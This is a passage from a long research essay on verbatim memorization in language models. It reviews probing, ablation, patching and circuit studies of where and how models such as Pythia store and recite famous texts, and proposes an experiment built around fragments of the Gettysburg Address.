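At the last layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, the probe distinguished originals from paraphrases with 99.2 percent accuracy and paraphrases from other paraphrases with 45.5 percent accuracy, a gap of 53.7 percentage points.

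| Model | Memorized texts | Average gap over all layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.347 | 0.537, layer 6 of 6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | 0.191 | 0.449, layer 21 of 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.297 | 0.471, layer 11 of 32 |

The subtraction makes a large difference in the bigger models. In their middle layers, a probe distinguished the two sets of paraphrases with an accuracy of about 0.7 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in Mistral. Without the second comparison, a researcher would have attributed all of that accuracy to memorization.

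Much of the gap that remains after the subtraction comes from something other than memorization. An untrained Pythia-70M, which has random weights and has memorized nothing, still had an average gap of 0.188. The trained model's gap was 0.323 on the same seven texts (the figure of 0.347 comes from a set of eight). One likely reason is that the originals share something that both sets of paraphrases lack. For example, both paraphrases of the MIT licence turn a permission into a refusal, so comparing them with each other would not reveal that a probe had learned to detect permission.

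The untrained network's gap was largest after the first layer, at 0.327, and had disappeared by the last. The trained network's gap reached 0.643 after layer 4 and was still 0.241 after layer 6. So the later layers provide better evidence of memorization than the average does.

In a further check, Rupa and Andy matched memorized and unmemorized continuations for vocabulary and gave them the same opening. The probe's accuracy on Pythia-70M was then only 59 to 73 percent, which is better than guessing but suggests that the probe had relied heavily on particular words. They also assembled 30 memorized passages from Pythia's training data, used ordinary documents instead of paraphrases as controls, and found a gap of up to 0.413. However, 28 of the 30 passages came from GitHub, where many files contain the same licence header. If the set included near-copies of one header, holding out one passage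 would not have kept its words out of the probe's training set.

The main experiment used licences, two scraps of Python code, a Creative Commons notice and "Lorem ipsum", the imitation Latin that designers use as filler, but no speeches. This variety helps distinguish between the three readings of Benzon's phrase. In GPT-2 Medium, a probe trained only on licences, code and web notices correctly classified the imitation Latin every time at the layer with the largest gap. A recitation state would produce that result, but a genre region would not. However, the experiment included only one text of that kind, so the result is weak evidence for a general claim.

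### Removing the direction that the probe reads

A probe of this type computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, and its weights define a direction, w. Rupa and Andy tested whether Pythia-70M needs that direction in order to recite. With w scaled to length 1, they changed each state h at layer 4 to

h′ = h − (h · w)w,

which removes whatever part of the state lies along w. The gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model went on reciting the texts.

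They measured recall as the average log-probability of the correct tokens, in nats. A nat is the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms, so losing one nat divides a probability by e, about 2.7. Across the seven texts, recall fell by between 0.053 and 0.116 nats per token. The largest loss would lower a probability of 54 percent to 48 percent.

Rupa and Andy conclude that the signal the probe reads is separable from the mechanism that recites the text. Their result fits that conclusion but does not establish it, because the signal never fully disappeared. It partly recovered in later layers, and its average over all layers fell only from 0.323 to 0.193. In another experiment on the same model, they had to remove four directions to bring the probe's accuracy below 55 percent. Recall may therefore have survived because enough of the signal remained. The memorized texts also lost two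 to five times as much log-probability per token as ordinary text, which lost 0.025 nats, so the removed direction may have contributed a little to recall.

Rupa and Andy found a cleaner separation in a toy model they trained to recite nine invented strings. They identified the three attention heads, out of 32, that mattered most for recall. (Attention heads are parallel units that bring in information from earlier positions.) They then retrained the model so that memorized and control prompts looked alike at those three heads. The probability of reciting a string fell from 0.98 to about 0.00003, but a probe on the model's full state was still right 83 to 89 percent of the time.

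This model had fewer than a million parameters, and its strings were unlike anything a language model learns from the web. When Rupa and Andy taught Pythia-70M a new string by fine-tuning, a probe trained on the model's naturally memorized texts did no better than chance on that string at nearly every layer. Results from planted strings may therefore not apply to a speech that appears thousands of times in a model's training data.

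### Why another experiment found the opposite

Slonski reports in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* that he could switch off memorization in Pythia 1B by changing its activations along his probes' directions. He replaced each set of activations a with

a′ = a − α(a · w)²w,

where α sets the strength. The model's loss on memorized passages rose to about the level of unmemorized ones, and its loss on unmemorized passages barely changed. Given Martin Luther King's words as far as "one day live in a", Pythia normally predicts "nation" almost with certainty. After the intervention, its top predictions were "house" at 22 percent, "place" at 11 percent and "world" at 6 percent, and "nation" was not among the first five. Slonski takes this as evidence that the probes had found features that cause recitation and do not merely accompany it.

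Let p = a · w be the strength of the signal before the change. Rupa and Andy set p to 0, while Slonski's formula changes it to p − αp². With α at 0.5, a weak signal of 1 becomes 0.5, but a strong signal of 4 becomes −4, which is equally strong but indicates that the text is unmemorized. Slonski's intervention can therefore give later layers a strong signal that the text is unfamiliar, which might prevent a model from reciting a text it could still recite if the signal were only erased.

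The number of layers also differed. Rupa and Andy changed a single layer, and later layers rebuilt part of the signal. Slonski allowed changes throughout the model, with a separate strength for each layer and type of activation. But the number of layers cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues suppressed recitation by correcting the activations at one layer. In Pythia-2.8B, their correction reduced the share of test passages completed word for word from 52.87 to 6.93 percent. Unlike Slonski, they corrected along a direction chosen for its effect on the output.

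The tuning may matter most. Slonski chose how strongly to push along each direction with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and recombines the best settings found so far. The goal was to make memorized passages as hard to predict as unmemorized ones without affecting the unmemorized ones. Rupa and Andy tuned nothing. A search that rewards the loss of recall might find a damaging combination of pushes even if each direction had little to do with reciting. A good control would run the same search with random directions. If that also disabled memorization without affecting other text, the success would have come from the search.

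Pythia 1B also has about fourteen times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one attention head is enough to stop memorization in smaller models, so recall may work more simply in small models than in large ones. Running both interventions on the same model and texts would show how much size matters.

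There is also a statistical reason why a probe's direction can have little effect. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number, such as the year in which a person was born. Suppose the activations vary along several uncorrelated directions. A regression probe then gives each direction the weight

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

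where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. Take a direction with variance 4 and covariance 1, and another, along which the states hardly differ, with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates. With λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.001.

To test the effect of this, Emneby and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B prompts about people born in the twentieth century. They took the model's internal state for one person, replaced the part along the probe's direction with the same part of its state for another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved toward the second person's. With an ordinary probe, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalized probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained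 to change the output reduced it to 6.4. Yet the ordinary probe had predicted birth years better than either of the others on the examples used to fit it.

Rupa and Andy used probes that sort texts into two classes, which this analysis does not cover. But when they held out one of seven texts, they trained on only six originals and six paraphrases, each in 24 contexts, and a state in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers. Many directions would separate so few texts. The model may hardly use the direction they removed, and may rely more on another that identifies memorized text just as well.

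The two experiments can therefore both be right. Erasing one detection direction at one layer does not necessarily stop a model from reciting a text, but strong pushes tuned to stop it can. A region for the Gettysburg Address could therefore still exist even if the model recited the speech after a researcher removed its supposed direction. A heavily tuned push that destroyed the speech would not establish that there is a region unless the same push also worked on texts not used in the tuning.

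### What a state contains and what the model uses

A cue could also help a model use information that it already has. Dai and colleagues separate the two in their study of membership signals, the traces that show whether a text was in a model's training data. They measure how well the state at each layer predicts the next token of a text, first with a trained probe and then with the model's own output step applied directly to that layer. For comparison, they use a baseline that knows only how common each token is. With L for the loss in each case, the scores at layer ℓ are

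D(ℓ) = L_baseline − L_probe(ℓ)

U(ℓ) = L_baseline − L_output(ℓ)

G(ℓ) = D(ℓ) − U(ℓ)

D is the information that a simple probe can decode, and U is the part that the model's output step can already read. A large G in a middle layer means that the state contains more information about the next token than the model could express at that point.

Dai and colleagues tracked these scores while training Tulu2-7B, an open model, on competition mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions raised both D and U more for the training problems than for held-out problems. They also used reinforcement learning to make the model reconstruct texts it may have seen. This made the solutions harder for the model's output step to read overall, but less so for the training problems. By the last layer, the difference in U reached 0.20 nats per token in favour of the training problems, while D showed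 no comparable difference. So training can change how well a model uses information about particular texts without changing how much of that information its states contain.

Exchanging states between the original and the retrained model showed that the difference arose between layers 8 and 20 on one set of problems. On the other set, it showed only that the difference arose after layer 8.

Benzon's cue might have had a similar effect. If ChatGPT's activations at "fought here have thus" already contained enough information to identify the speech, the cue may have led later positions to use that information. The comparison is loose, since Dai and colleagues changed a model's weights and Benzon changed only the prompt. But it suggests testing whether a probe can identify the speech from the state at "thus", before any cue appears.

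### A proposed experiment

No one seems to have combined these methods with Benzon's prompts. The following protocol is a proposal, and its predictions are untested.

**Texts.** The experiment needs an open model with public training data, such as Pythia or OLMo, and famous speeches that the model can continue from the middle as well as from the start. Each speech needs an unmemorized partner of similar date, length and style. The experiment also needs memorized licences, each with an unmemorized partner, because testing only speeches cannot distinguish a genre region from a recitation state. Finding enough speeches could be the hardest part. Even the original GPT-3 could continue only a minority of the famous speeches that Ippolito and colleagues tried, and many open models are much smaller.

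From each text, the researcher takes several sentence openings, several complete phrases from inside sentences, and several boundary-crossing fragments. All have the same number of tokens, which removes the difference in length that complicates Benzon's results.

**Cues.** Every fragment appears in three prompts, and the true cue also appears without a fragment:

| Condition | Prompt |
|---|---|
| No cue | "fought here have thus" is a fragment from a text. The title of the text is |
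| True cue | "fought here have thus" is a fragment from a very well-known speech. The title of the text is |
| False cue | "fought here have thus" is a fragment from a very well-known software licence. The title of the text is |
| Cue alone | This question is about a very well-known speech. The title of the text is |

All four prompts ask for a title, so the cue is no longer needed to make the request clear. They also end with the same words, so the researcher can compare states at the same token. For licence fragments, the true and false cues are swapped.

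Small changes in wording can affect the signal. For unmemorized speeches, Slonski's signal at layer 5 was about half as strong after "Here is a random text" as after "Here is a text". The experiment should therefore use several versions of each cue, including one that avoids the word "speech", such as "something that a famous person read out to a crowd".

The model's probability for "Gettysburg" at the end of each prompt measures how likely it is to name the speech. If that probability is as high after the cue alone as after the cue with Lincoln's words, the words contributed nothing, and Benzon's result can be explained without a region.

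To measure reciting, the researcher puts the cue before the fragment and lets the model continue from "thus". Some of the right words are easy to guess, so the score should compare the model with one that has seen the speech much less often. Zhang and colleagues use

ω_t = log P_model(token t) − log P_reference(token t),

where both probabilities depend on the preceding words. An early training checkpoint of the same model can serve as the reference. "Far" would probably score close to zero, while "so nobly advanced" should score much higher if the later version has memorized the speech.

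The researcher trains three probes on the model's states on sentence openings given without a cue. One separates the Gettysburg Address from all other texts, one separates speeches from licences, and one separates memorized texts from their unmemorized partners. The probes for genre and memorization must work on texts left out of their training, as in Rupa and Andy's method. The Gettysburg probe can't be tested on other texts because it identifies only one, so it must work on sentences from a different part of the speech that share no distinctive words with its training sentences. Two of Dai and colleagues' checks are worth adding: a classifier given only the words of the prompts, and a probe trained on shuffled labels.

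The main test is on boundary-crossing fragments, with and without the cue. Slonski's cue raised the signal even for speeches that Pythia had not memorized, so a rise for Lincoln's speech would not be enough. If s is a probe's average score, the quantity of interest is

E = (s with true cue − s with no cue) for memorized speeches − (s with true cue − s with no cue) for their unmemorized partners.

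A positive E on the memorization probe would mean that the cue has a larger effect when there is something to recall. Fragments from the same speech are not independent evidence, so the margin of error should depend on the number of speeches, not the number of prompts.

**Patching.** Finally, the researcher tries to reproduce the cue's effect without its words. Copying the whole state from the cued Gettysburg prompt into the uncued one would be a poor test, since that state may already contain the answer. A better source is the average change that the cue makes to fragments from other speeches:

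m = average of (h with true cue − h with no cue)

The researcher adds m to the states of the uncued Gettysburg prompt and measures the probability of the speech's name. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes a similar technique, which adds the difference between the states of an explicit and an implicit prompt to the implicit prompt's state. The paper reports a check in which making this change at the last layer reproduced the explicit prompt's output to within half a percent in three models. The middle layers are more informative for Benzon's conjecture, because the model's next word is already determined by the last layer.

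The experiment should add the direction at every word of the ending that the prompts share, and at several consecutive layers. When Dai and colleagues added a direction at one layer, hoping to strengthen a membership signal, most of the added direction had faded by the last layer and the improvement was not statistically significant. Adding it at four consecutive layers gave a modest improvement. The control would be a random vector of the same length.

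The three readings predict different results:

| Observation | Text region | Genre region | Recitation state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe that works on new prompts | Gettysburg against everything else | Speeches against licences | Memorized against unmemorized |
| True cue with Lincoln's fragment | Moves the state into the Gettysburg region | Moves it into the speech region | Raises the memorization signal |
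| True cue with an unmemorized speech | Does not move it into the Gettysburg region | Moves it into the speech region | Raises the signal less, or only briefly |
| False cue with Lincoln's fragment | Has little effect | Moves it away from the speech region | Works about as well as the true cue |
| Cue alone | Leaves the state outside the Gettysburg region | Moves it into the speech region | Raises the signal little without words to recall |
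| Changes that help when added to the uncued prompt | Only those from other Gettysburg fragments | Those from any speech | Those from any memorized text, including licences |

The cue might also make "Gettysburg" much more likely while no probe works on new prompts and no added change has any effect. That would count against all three readings and suggest that the cue and the fragment separately make the name more likely. Results could also differ between naming the text and reciting it. A genre region might help the model find the title, while a recitation state determines whether it can continue from "thus" with Lincoln's words.

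## Where the words of a memorized text are held

Even if a researcher found a state that reliably led a model to recite the Gettysburg Address, the words would still have to come from the weights. If a small group of weights held the whole speech, a region in activation space might just be the set of states that cause the model to use those weights. If the words depended on weights throughout the model, a state could at most start a process that many parts of the model then continued. Researchers have evidence for both arrangements, mostly from small open models and texts other than speeches.

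### Early layers and rare words

The case that a model holds memorized words in a particular location began with a study of idioms. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* that a model that completes "crying over spilt" with "milk" has probably memorized the phrase, because wine and juice can also be spilt. They collected 814 idioms of at least four words, leaving out those whose last word a model could guess from part of the phrase. They tested two sizes of GPT-2 and two of BERT, an older Google model. The smaller GPT-2 completed 364 of the idioms.

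To follow a prediction as it formed, the researchers applied the model's output step to the state at every layer. This ranks all the tokens as if the model had stopped at that layer. For memorized idioms, the final word first climbed from a rank in the thousands to near the top, while its probability stayed low. In the upper layers, its probability rose steeply, ending above 0.6. For other idioms and for ordinary text from Wikipedia, the two phases were less distinct and the final probability was about 0.2.

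Haviv and colleagues also set most of the neurons' contributions to zero, in up to three consecutive layers at a time. Doing this in the first layer changed the prediction for all 100 memorized idioms, but doing it in the upper layers rarely did. They concluded that early layers retrieve the memorized word. However, the test included only memorized idioms, so it doesn't show that early layers matter more for recall than for any other prediction. Completing an idiom also requires only one word, whereas reciting the Gettysburg Address requires about 300 tokens in the right order.

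In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues studied longer texts in GPT-Neo-125M. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 passages from its training data and counted a passage as memorized if the model produced the next 50 exactly. It did so for 442.

They then measured gradients. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the model's loss on a passage changes as that weight changes, so a large gradient marks a weight to which the passage is sensitive. Gradients were larger overall for unmemorized passages, which the model predicts less well. But for memorized passages, more of the gradient was in the lower layers. (One of their figure captions has this backwards.)

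These gradients also helped with removing the passages. Stoehr and colleagues adjusted the weights to make

−L(memorized passage) + D(other passages)

as small as possible, where L is the loss and D measures how far the model's predictions on other passages have moved from the original ones. Adjusting only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients removed memorized passages more thoroughly than adjusting all the weights, and did less damage to the others. A random 0.1 percent did not work at all.

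One attention head in layer 1 stood out. It attended more to tokens that were rarer in the training data, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and frequency rank. In one passage, replacing the word "email" with a random token made the model get 45 of the 50 previously correct tokens wrong, even though "email" came about 20 tokens before the continuation began. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify a passage by a "bag of its rare words" and use that to look up the rest.

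If ChatGPT worked this way, "fought here have thus" would give it very little to look up, because all four words are common. "Country from whose bourn", which ChatGPT recognized at once, contains the rare word "bourn". Benzon's cue would not directly improve the lookup, since "well-known" and "speech" don't occur in Lincoln's text. It would have to help in some other way, such as by making the names of famous speeches more likely.

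More recent work on Pythia also points to the lower layers. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues examined how training writes a passage into the weights. They calculated how much each update to the weights changes the loss on a passage:

change in loss = −(sensitivity to the weights) × (size of the update) × cos(angle)

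The cosine measures how closely the direction of the update matches the direction that would reduce the loss fastest. It is positive when training on a passage moves the weights in a direction that helps the model predict that passage. In Pythia-1B, the cosine averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for passages that the model recites and that appear many times in the training data, and about 0.18 for passages it never memorized. Both the cosine and the sensitivity were highest in the lower layers.

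Eichin and colleagues then set to zero the parameters that had contributed most to memorization. Removing about one in 50,000 parameters stopped Pythia-1B from reciting any of the memorized passages in their sample, and the loss on other passages changed by less than 0.1. They chose the parameters using the same passages they tested the removal on, so the result doesn't show that these parameters matter for other texts. It also doesn't show that the parameters contain the words, because they might only be needed to retrieve words stored elsewhere.

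### A passage planted during training

Nobody can check what a model would have done if it had never seen a text like the Gettysburg Address. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) solved this problem in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by adding new passages to the training data themselves. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on the same data in the same order, but for one copy, the treatment model, they also inserted the new passages at regular intervals. The other copy was the control.

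The passages were 100 extracts of 256 tokens from web pages published after the collection of Pythia's training data. Huang and colleagues also made a shuffled copy of each, with the same tokens in random order. After seeing a passage once in a batch of 128 texts, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce an average of only 12 tokens at best, and about five if the passage was shuffled. With repetition, models from later in training memorized longer stretches, and they nearly always did better with the original passages than with the shuffled ones. So a model memorizes a passage more easily if it can already predict some of the language.

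To find out where the information about a planted passage was, Huang and colleagues used activation patching. They gave the treatment model a trigger, the opening words that lead it to recite the rest. They then replaced the residual stream at one trigger token and one layer with the state from a random text, and checked whether the next memorized token changed. If q_l(t) is the share of replacements at location l that change token t, its dependence on the trigger is

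d_t = the largest q_l(t) over all locations l

(Their printed formula amounts to taking the smallest value, but only the largest fits their statement that the first token always scores 1.)

Many memorized tokens did not depend on the trigger in this sense, and dependence on it became less common as the recitation went on. Some tokens depended instead on the surrounding grammar. For example, the object of a verb depended on the verb, and a closing bracket on the opening one. When a token did depend on the trigger, it usually depended on states in the middle layers, which suggests that those states encode something more abstract than the identity of single words. Huang and colleagues found no state in the trigger that determined the whole passage. They ran this experiment on 50 planted passages in the 160-million-parameter model and found similar patterns in 50 naturally memorized texts in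 the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

The method probably underestimates how much the trigger matters. It changes one state at a time, so if several positions hold the same information, replacing one copy may have no effect, as in the models that infer a task from worked examples. A token can also be memorized without depending on the trigger. For example, a model that has produced "Four score and seven" may need to have memorized the speech to continue with "years ago our fathers brought forth", but it can continue from those words instead of the trigger.

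Even so, Zhang and colleagues similarly concluded, using their reference model, that many positions in a recited passage have little to do with recall. Their method for suppressing recitation therefore corrects a state only where a probe's reading passes a threshold.

### Moving states into a model that never saw the text

Huang and colleagues' second experiment tests more directly what a state can contain. They gave the same trigger to both versions of the 160-million-parameter model and copied states from the treatment model into the control. If those states contained the passage in a form that any similar model could use, the control should have generated the passage.

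Copying a state between the two models reproduced only the beginning of the memorized text. Copying the state at the last layer produced the right next token 85 percent of the time, but this mainly confirms that the two models' states are interchangeable, because the last layer's state already determines the next token. At other layers, some copies produced one or two memorized tokens, but almost none produced four. Huang and colleagues had already excluded the roughly one quarter of memorized tokens that the control model could predict without help.

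They also tested how much of the work the control model's own weights could do. For a block of neurons or attention heads in one layer, they measured how often the control produced the memorized token in three conditions: when they copied the surrounding states but not the block's input (p_none), when they copied its input as well (p_in), and when they copied its finished output (p_out). The score is

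R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

If these rates were 10, 40 and 60 percent, R would be 0.6, meaning that the control model's block would raise the rate 60 percent as much as the treatment model's block. For a single token, R was above 0.5 in most layers, even though the control model had never learned the passage. R was only about 0.3 for the neurons in layers 1 and 3 and the attention heads in layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues think these blocks probably store some of the memorized information.

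Their results therefore agree with the earlier work that the lower layers are important, but disagree about how separate memorization is from the rest of the model. They argue that a model recites partly by ordinary prediction, using weights it also uses for other text. This would explain why better language models memorize more, and why removing a memorized text often damages other abilities.

### Texts that survive attempts to remove them

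If a few weights held a passage and nothing else, changing those weights should remove the passage for every prompt. Huang and colleagues tried three removal methods on GPT-Neo-125M, including the sparse fine-tuning that Stoehr and colleagues had used. For each passage, the model had memorized a 50-token continuation of a 50-token prompt. After the removal, the researchers tried the original prompt and about 1,000 variations, some longer or shorter and others with one word replaced by a similar word. They recorded the best result among the variations for each passage.

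| Removal method | Correct tokens, original prompt | Correct tokens, longer or shorter prompts | Correct tokens, one word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (training the model away from the passage) | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

After the first two methods, the model could still produce 22 percent of the passages in full with the original prompt and 56 percent with the variations. Neuron pruning was less affected by the variations, but it often left the model repeating itself.

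This comparison somewhat favours the variations, because it sets the best of many attempts against a single one. Some of the longer prompts also included up to 20 tokens of the continuation. But luck can't explain 50 correct tokens in a row, so the weights must still have held most of what the model needed, and the removal had mainly blocked one way of reaching that information.

The result gives some support to Benzon's conjecture. Huang and colleagues describe the trigger as a set of states with "high-level features that numerous inputs can lead to". This resembles a region, which differently worded prompts should also be able to reach. However, they did not check whether the states from different prompts lie near one another. They also describe the states as spread over several tokens, whereas a region, as defined earlier, concerns the state at one position.

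### Starting and continuing

Lasy and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two sides. They studied circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's components that reproduce most of its behaviour on one task. GPT-Neo-125M has about 32,500 such connections. To measure how well a circuit stands in for the whole model, they used

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score, b is the whole model's score on normal prompts and b′ is its score on altered ones. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. They looked for the smallest circuits that reached 0.85, and treated any with more than 5 percent of the connections as too noisy to investigate further.

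A circuit of 141 connections, or 0.43 percent of the total, was enough to influence whether the model started to recite, and 14 connections were enough for continuing a recitation. Disrupting the starting circuit in passages the model was already reciting reduced the share of correct next tokens from 97 to about 12 percent. The 14-connection continuing circuit reached a faithfulness of only 0.41 on the starting task, while a larger continuing circuit, also with 141 connections, reached 0.73.

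Lasy and colleagues found these circuits using Wikipedia passages and then tested them on other kinds of text. As with computer code, stopping a recitation was much easier than causing one. Disrupting the 14 connections reduced the share of correct tokens from 86.4 to 20.5 percent for emails and from 90.5 to 4.5 percent for web pages. Attempts to restore recitation on web pages raised the share from 5.2 to 23.8 percent according to the paper's main text, but only to 8.15 percent according to its appendix. Lasy and colleagues suggest that stopping recitation is easier because it may only require making some other word more likely, while causing it may require a mechanism specific to the kind of text.

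One proposal is that memorization has two parts, a trigger circuit that controls when the model uses memorized content and a storage system spread through the model. If the trigger circuit is small, it could be easy to disrupt even if the words are hard to remove. For the Gettysburg Address, Benzon's cue might act on the trigger without affecting how the model stores Lincoln's words.

The evidence for this is still thin. The circuits worked poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from carefully matched prompts. Many of the "decisions" to recite were also tiny. In one example, the prompt introduces a South Korean fencer, and the model either ends the sentence there, as in the memorized article, or continues with "who". Choosing a full stop in a formulaic biography may have little in common with recognizing a famous speech.

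### Different kinds of memorized text

Some of the disagreement about location could come from studying different kinds of text. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues divided the texts that Pythia models can reproduce into three groups. Recitation covers texts with more than five copies in the training data. Reconstruction covers texts that follow an obvious pattern, such as a list of increasing numbers, which a model could complete correctly without having seen them. Recollection covers the rest, mostly texts with few copies.

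The threshold for recitation is partly empirical. Prashanth and colleagues found that the model's confidence distinguished memorized from unmemorized texts best for texts with six copies, and hardly at all for those with very many. Recitation made up most of the memorized texts at every model size, but the share of recollection grew from 4.49 percent in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34 percent in the largest (12 billion).

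Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether these groups reflect different processes inside the model. They recorded the attention weights, which show how much each token draws on each earlier one, for memorized and unmemorized texts in Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. They then trained small image-recognition networks to distinguish the groups using these weights. The networks should be able to separate two groups that involve different mechanisms.

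They scored each division by F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false identifications, and took the result for the worst group. The original division, with unmemorized texts as a fourth group, scored 64.7 percent. A simpler division into guessed, recalled and unmemorized texts scored 89.0 percent. A text counts as guessed if at least about half of its continuation follows from the prompt. Having fewer groups makes the task easier, but the simpler division still does better after a correction for chance:

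(F1 − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives about 0.53 for the original division, where chance is 25 percent, and 0.84 for the new one, where it is 33 percent.

Recollection did not form a distinct group. The number of copies also did not seem to change the mechanism, although a model needs to see many copies of a text to memorize it. The Gettysburg Address would count as recitation in the first scheme and almost certainly as recall in the second, since a model could not guess "our fathers brought forth" from "Four score and seven years ago".

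Guessed and recalled texts also involved different layers. In the largest model, which has 36 layers, the attention patterns that identified guessed texts were strongest around layer 6. The patterns that identified recalled texts were strongest in the last few layers, where each token drew mainly on the few tokens just before it. Dentan and colleagues therefore suggest that Stoehr and colleagues found a low-layer attention head because 54 percent of their passages were computer code, which is easier to guess.

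This can't be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues removed code and repeating patterns from their samples and still found the lower layers most involved. But they looked at where training affects a passage, while Dentan and colleagues looked at which attention patterns help a classifier recognize one. Both could be right if lower layers hold much of what a model needs to find a memorized word and upper layers help determine the exact wording. Haviv and colleagues' two phases would fit that account. However, Dentan and colleagues examined only attention, and they did not change the patterns to see whether recitation stopped.

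The samples in this research may also be a poor guide to speeches. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, found that code and other strictly structured text made up 74.3 percent of what Pythia-12B had memorized, and free prose only 8.6 percent. In OLMo2-32B, a newer and larger open model, structured text made up 39.8 percent and prose 48.1 percent, although the prose figure includes one mixed collection. A random sample of Pythia's memorized texts is therefore mostly unlike the Gettysburg Address.

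### Evidence from larger models

Chen and colleagues compared 20 models from six families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In one experiment they added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer:

h′ = h + ε, where the typical size of ε is α times the typical size of the numbers in h

They varied α from 0.1 to 0.5. The noise disturbed the early layers most, and the models partly recovered in later ones. The recovery was weaker on memorized texts, which suggests that recitation depends on more exact states than ordinary prediction does. Stoehr and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing one word of the prompt disrupted memorized passages less, on average, than unmemorized ones. The results may differ because a changed word leaves the other 49 tokens of the prompt intact, while the noise affects the states at every position.

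Because of this sensitivity, a region for a famous text, if one exists, would probably be small. An internal state that is only roughly right might not make the model start reciting the speech, so pushing the model toward the average of the states produced by several prompts could fail even if each prompt works by itself.

Chen and colleagues also switched off attention heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with the average of the others in its layer. Mostly the same heads mattered for different texts of one kind, and a small set mattered for most kinds of text. This is some evidence that all recitation shares a process, as the idea of a recitation state suggests, but shared components don't guarantee similar states. The important heads were in similar layers within a family of models but in different layers across families, so we shouldn't expect ChatGPT to have a counterpart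 in the same place as the head that Stoehr and colleagues found in GPT-Neo.

Eichin and colleagues found that disabling a single attention head stopped memorization only in models of up to one billion parameters. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant heads suppresses verbatim memorization in three somewhat larger models, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. None of these studies tested a commercial chat model, and even a model with 32 billion parameters is probably small compared with the largest current systems.

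### A state that starts a speech without containing it

Huang and colleagues' results make it very unlikely that a point in activation space contains the whole speech, which is one version of Benzon's conjecture. If it did, the closely related control model should have been able to recover more than one or two tokens from the copied states. The results do not rule out a state that selects a speech whose wording is stored in the weights. Such a state needs far less information, and the control model could not have used it because it had never learned the passage.

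In a recitation, then, the fragment and the cue might produce a state that makes "Four" likely. Within a few tokens, the model's own output would be distinctive enough for it to continue with little help from the cue. This would fit the finding that fewer tokens depend on the trigger as a recitation goes on.

The starting state could matter again wherever the latest words allow several continuations. The last sentence of the Gettysburg Address contains "that" six times, each followed by a different word, so the model needs more than the word "that" to continue correctly. The preceding words usually provide enough information, but most of them are missing when the prompt is a fragment from the middle of the speech.

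Neither of Huang and colleagues' patching experiments tested whether a state can start a recitation in a model that has learned the text. In the first, they put states from random texts into a prompt that already triggered the passage. In the second, they put states from the treatment model, which had learned the passage, into a model that had not. To test whether states can start a recitation, a researcher could save the treatment model's states at the trigger, insert them into the same model while it processes an unrelated prompt of the same length, such as a weather report, and see whether it recites the passage.

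If the treatment model then recited the passage for 50 tokens or more and the control model did not, the copied states would have triggered a text stored only in the treatment model's weights. Inserting states from many differently worded triggers, and the average of those states, would show whether they form a region. If the treatment model also stopped after one or two tokens, the copied states would not be enough to start the text, and the original prompt must have contributed something that the researcher did not copy.

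## Why fragments that cut across phrases are hard to place

ChatGPT at first failed on all four of Benzon's boundary-crossing fragments from the Gettysburg Address, and he concluded that a fragment from inside a sentence is hard to identify if it ignores syntactic boundaries. But his boundary-crossing fragments have other things in common. Compare "fought here have thus", which failed, with "a new nation, conceived in Liberty", which ChatGPT recognized at once:

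| | "fought here have thus" | "a new nation, conceived in Liberty" |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four words | Six words |
| Wording | Four very common words | An unusual expression, "conceived in Liberty" |
| Syntax | Begins and ends inside a phrase | A complete noun phrase |
| Quoted by itself | Hardly ever | Often |
| Place in the speech | After 181 words | After 13 words |

Any of these differences could explain the result, but unusual wording explains the results for three of Benzon's other fragments better than syntax does. The model failed to place "To dedicate a portion of that field", a complete phrase of seven words, perhaps because it could appear in town council minutes. It did place "Country from whose bourn", from Hamlet, which cuts across two phrases. It also placed "We take increased devotion", which has only four words but includes the rare combination "increased devotion".

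Ending a fragment in the middle of a phrase doesn't seem to matter much. "But, in a larger sense, we can not dedicate" stops before the verb's object, and ChatGPT continued to the end of the speech. A model trained to continue unfinished text should be able to continue an unfinished phrase. If syntax matters, it probably matters more at the beginning of a fragment than at the end.

### Four rival explanations

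A fragment that cuts across phrases can still contain enough information to identify the speech. A search engine could find it from "fought here have thus", since few other texts are likely to contain those four words in that order. A language model has no index of exact strings, so it has to identify the speech from four common words, each of which appeared in millions of other texts in its training data.

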